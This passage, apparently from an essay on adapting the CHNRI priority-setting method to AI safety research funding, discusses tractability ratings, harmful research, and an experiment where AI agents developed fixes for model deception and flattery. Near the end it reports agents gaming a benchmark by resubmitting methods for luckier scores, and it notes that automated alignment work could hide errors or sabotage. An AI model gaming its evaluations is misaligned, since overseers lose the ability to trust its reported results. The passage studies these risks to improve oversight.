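The tractability statement in the 2025 survey didn't specify who would get the $10 million or which models they could use, so two experts could give different ratings because they imagined different recipients. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models, and one respondent wanted money to go to independent researchers and academics who would work with those models.

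A future survey could ask for two tractability ratings, one assuming access only to downloadable models and one assuming access to unreleased ones as well. If an area scored 4 for importance, and its tractability was 2.5 without access to unreleased models and 4 with it, access would raise its promise score from 10 to 16. A funder would then know to negotiate access before awarding the grant.

### Research that can only help

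The standard CHNRI criteria cover whether researchers could carry out a study ethically, but not whether its results could do harm, as they often could in AI safety. For example, one worry about the survey's top-ranked area is that forecasting capabilities might speed up their development. Respondents also noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with surveillance tools, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

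An average can hide this danger. Suppose 70% of a panel thinks a project would prevent 10 units of harm and 30% thinks it would cause 30. A yes/no question about whether the project would help gives it 70%, which looks healthy. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected result is:

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) = −2

So the project would do more harm than good on average, although most of the panel supports it.

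Multiplying importance by tractability makes this worse. If research is harmful overall, higher tractability should lower its promise score, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it always raises it. An area with an importance of 2 scores 2 if it is nearly impossible and 10 if it is easy. Negative ratings for harmful work would fix the arithmetic, and the AI security agenda's converted scale already included one, −10.

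Negative ratings aren't enough if only one or two panelists know about the danger. Organisers should let anyone flag an idea as dangerous before scoring, and have a small group of relevant experts examine it. One well-explained flag should be enough to trigger a review, but not to reject the idea. The group could also decide whether a project is worth doing but too risky to publish in full.

Safety work can also backfire less dramatically, when training a model out of one fault makes another worse. When Chen and colleagues retrained the early version of Opus 4.8, they had Sonnet 5 work on ten faults together and rejected any solution that made any of them significantly worse. Funders could make similar checks a condition of a grant.

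### Researchers' time as the scarce input

A panel that rates tractability has to estimate what a sum of money will buy. In most fields, the money mainly buys people's time, but Chen and colleagues' main experiments suggest that this is no longer true for some AI safety research.

The experiment covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

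A method's score on each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, shares of 40% and 10% give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, but shares of 40% and 0% give zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. The team also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

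Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The conditions favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the check on general abilities with a score above zero, a problem that a trial run might have revealed. The researchers also averaged only 2.5 years of safety experience. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods at a scale people can't match, not as a direct comparison of ability.

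The cost difference matters more for priority setting. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours of researchers' time or 2.5 million hours of agents' time, not counting the cost of the chips that train the models.

Respondents to the 2025 survey rated tractability before these results existed. If agents can now do much of the work in an area, its rating is out of date. An area that scored 4 for importance and 3 for tractability had a promise score of 12. Raising its tractability to 4.5 would increase that score to 18, the same as the area ranked tenth. If $10 million becomes far more than any measurable problem needs, all such problems will score close to 5 for tractability, and the rating will no longer distinguish between them.

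For these problems, testing ideas may be cheaper than ranking them. In an average CHNRI exercise, 48 experts each answer 15 questions about an idea. At ten seconds a question, each idea takes two hours of expert time, or $300 at $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, or about $6.40 for each of 150 methods, again excluding the cost of the chips. Expert guidance didn't seem to help the agents. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

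This works only where a benchmark can show whether a method succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe.

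Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to fuzzy tasks. Their monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the team could use benchmarks to check the work, and fuzzy tasks lack such a check.

Ranking also becomes worthwhile again when each test takes a long time. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers won't be able to try hundreds of fixes. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed. For now, models are poor judges of research proposals, so people will have to choose many of the experiments themselves.

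A panel should therefore treat measurable problems separately from the rest. For measurable problems, it should ask what AI agents can't yet supply, such as a better benchmark or access to a model. For the others, it can still ask what $10 million would achieve, but it should specify which AI tools the researchers would have.

### How each assumption fares

| Assumption | Verdict | Change for AI safety |
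|---|---|---|
| The problem changes slowly | Survives, because organisers can shorten the horizon | Keep a panel on call and give each ranking an expiry date |
| Experts can count the harm | Fails for percentages of harm prevented, survives for relative comparisons | Compare problems with one another and fund some work on every type of failure |
| Those at risk can speak for themselves | Needs changing | Let a public panel weigh the types of harm, and leave feasibility to researchers |
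| Experts are numerous and independent | Needs changing | Recruit from groups with different training, employers and funders |
| Researchers can study the real thing | Needs changing | Rate tractability with and without access to frontier models |
| Research only helps | Fails | Review flagged ideas before scoring, and allow negative ratings |
| Researchers' time is the scarce input | Fails where good benchmarks exist, survives elsewhere | Test measurable ideas directly and use the panel for the rest |
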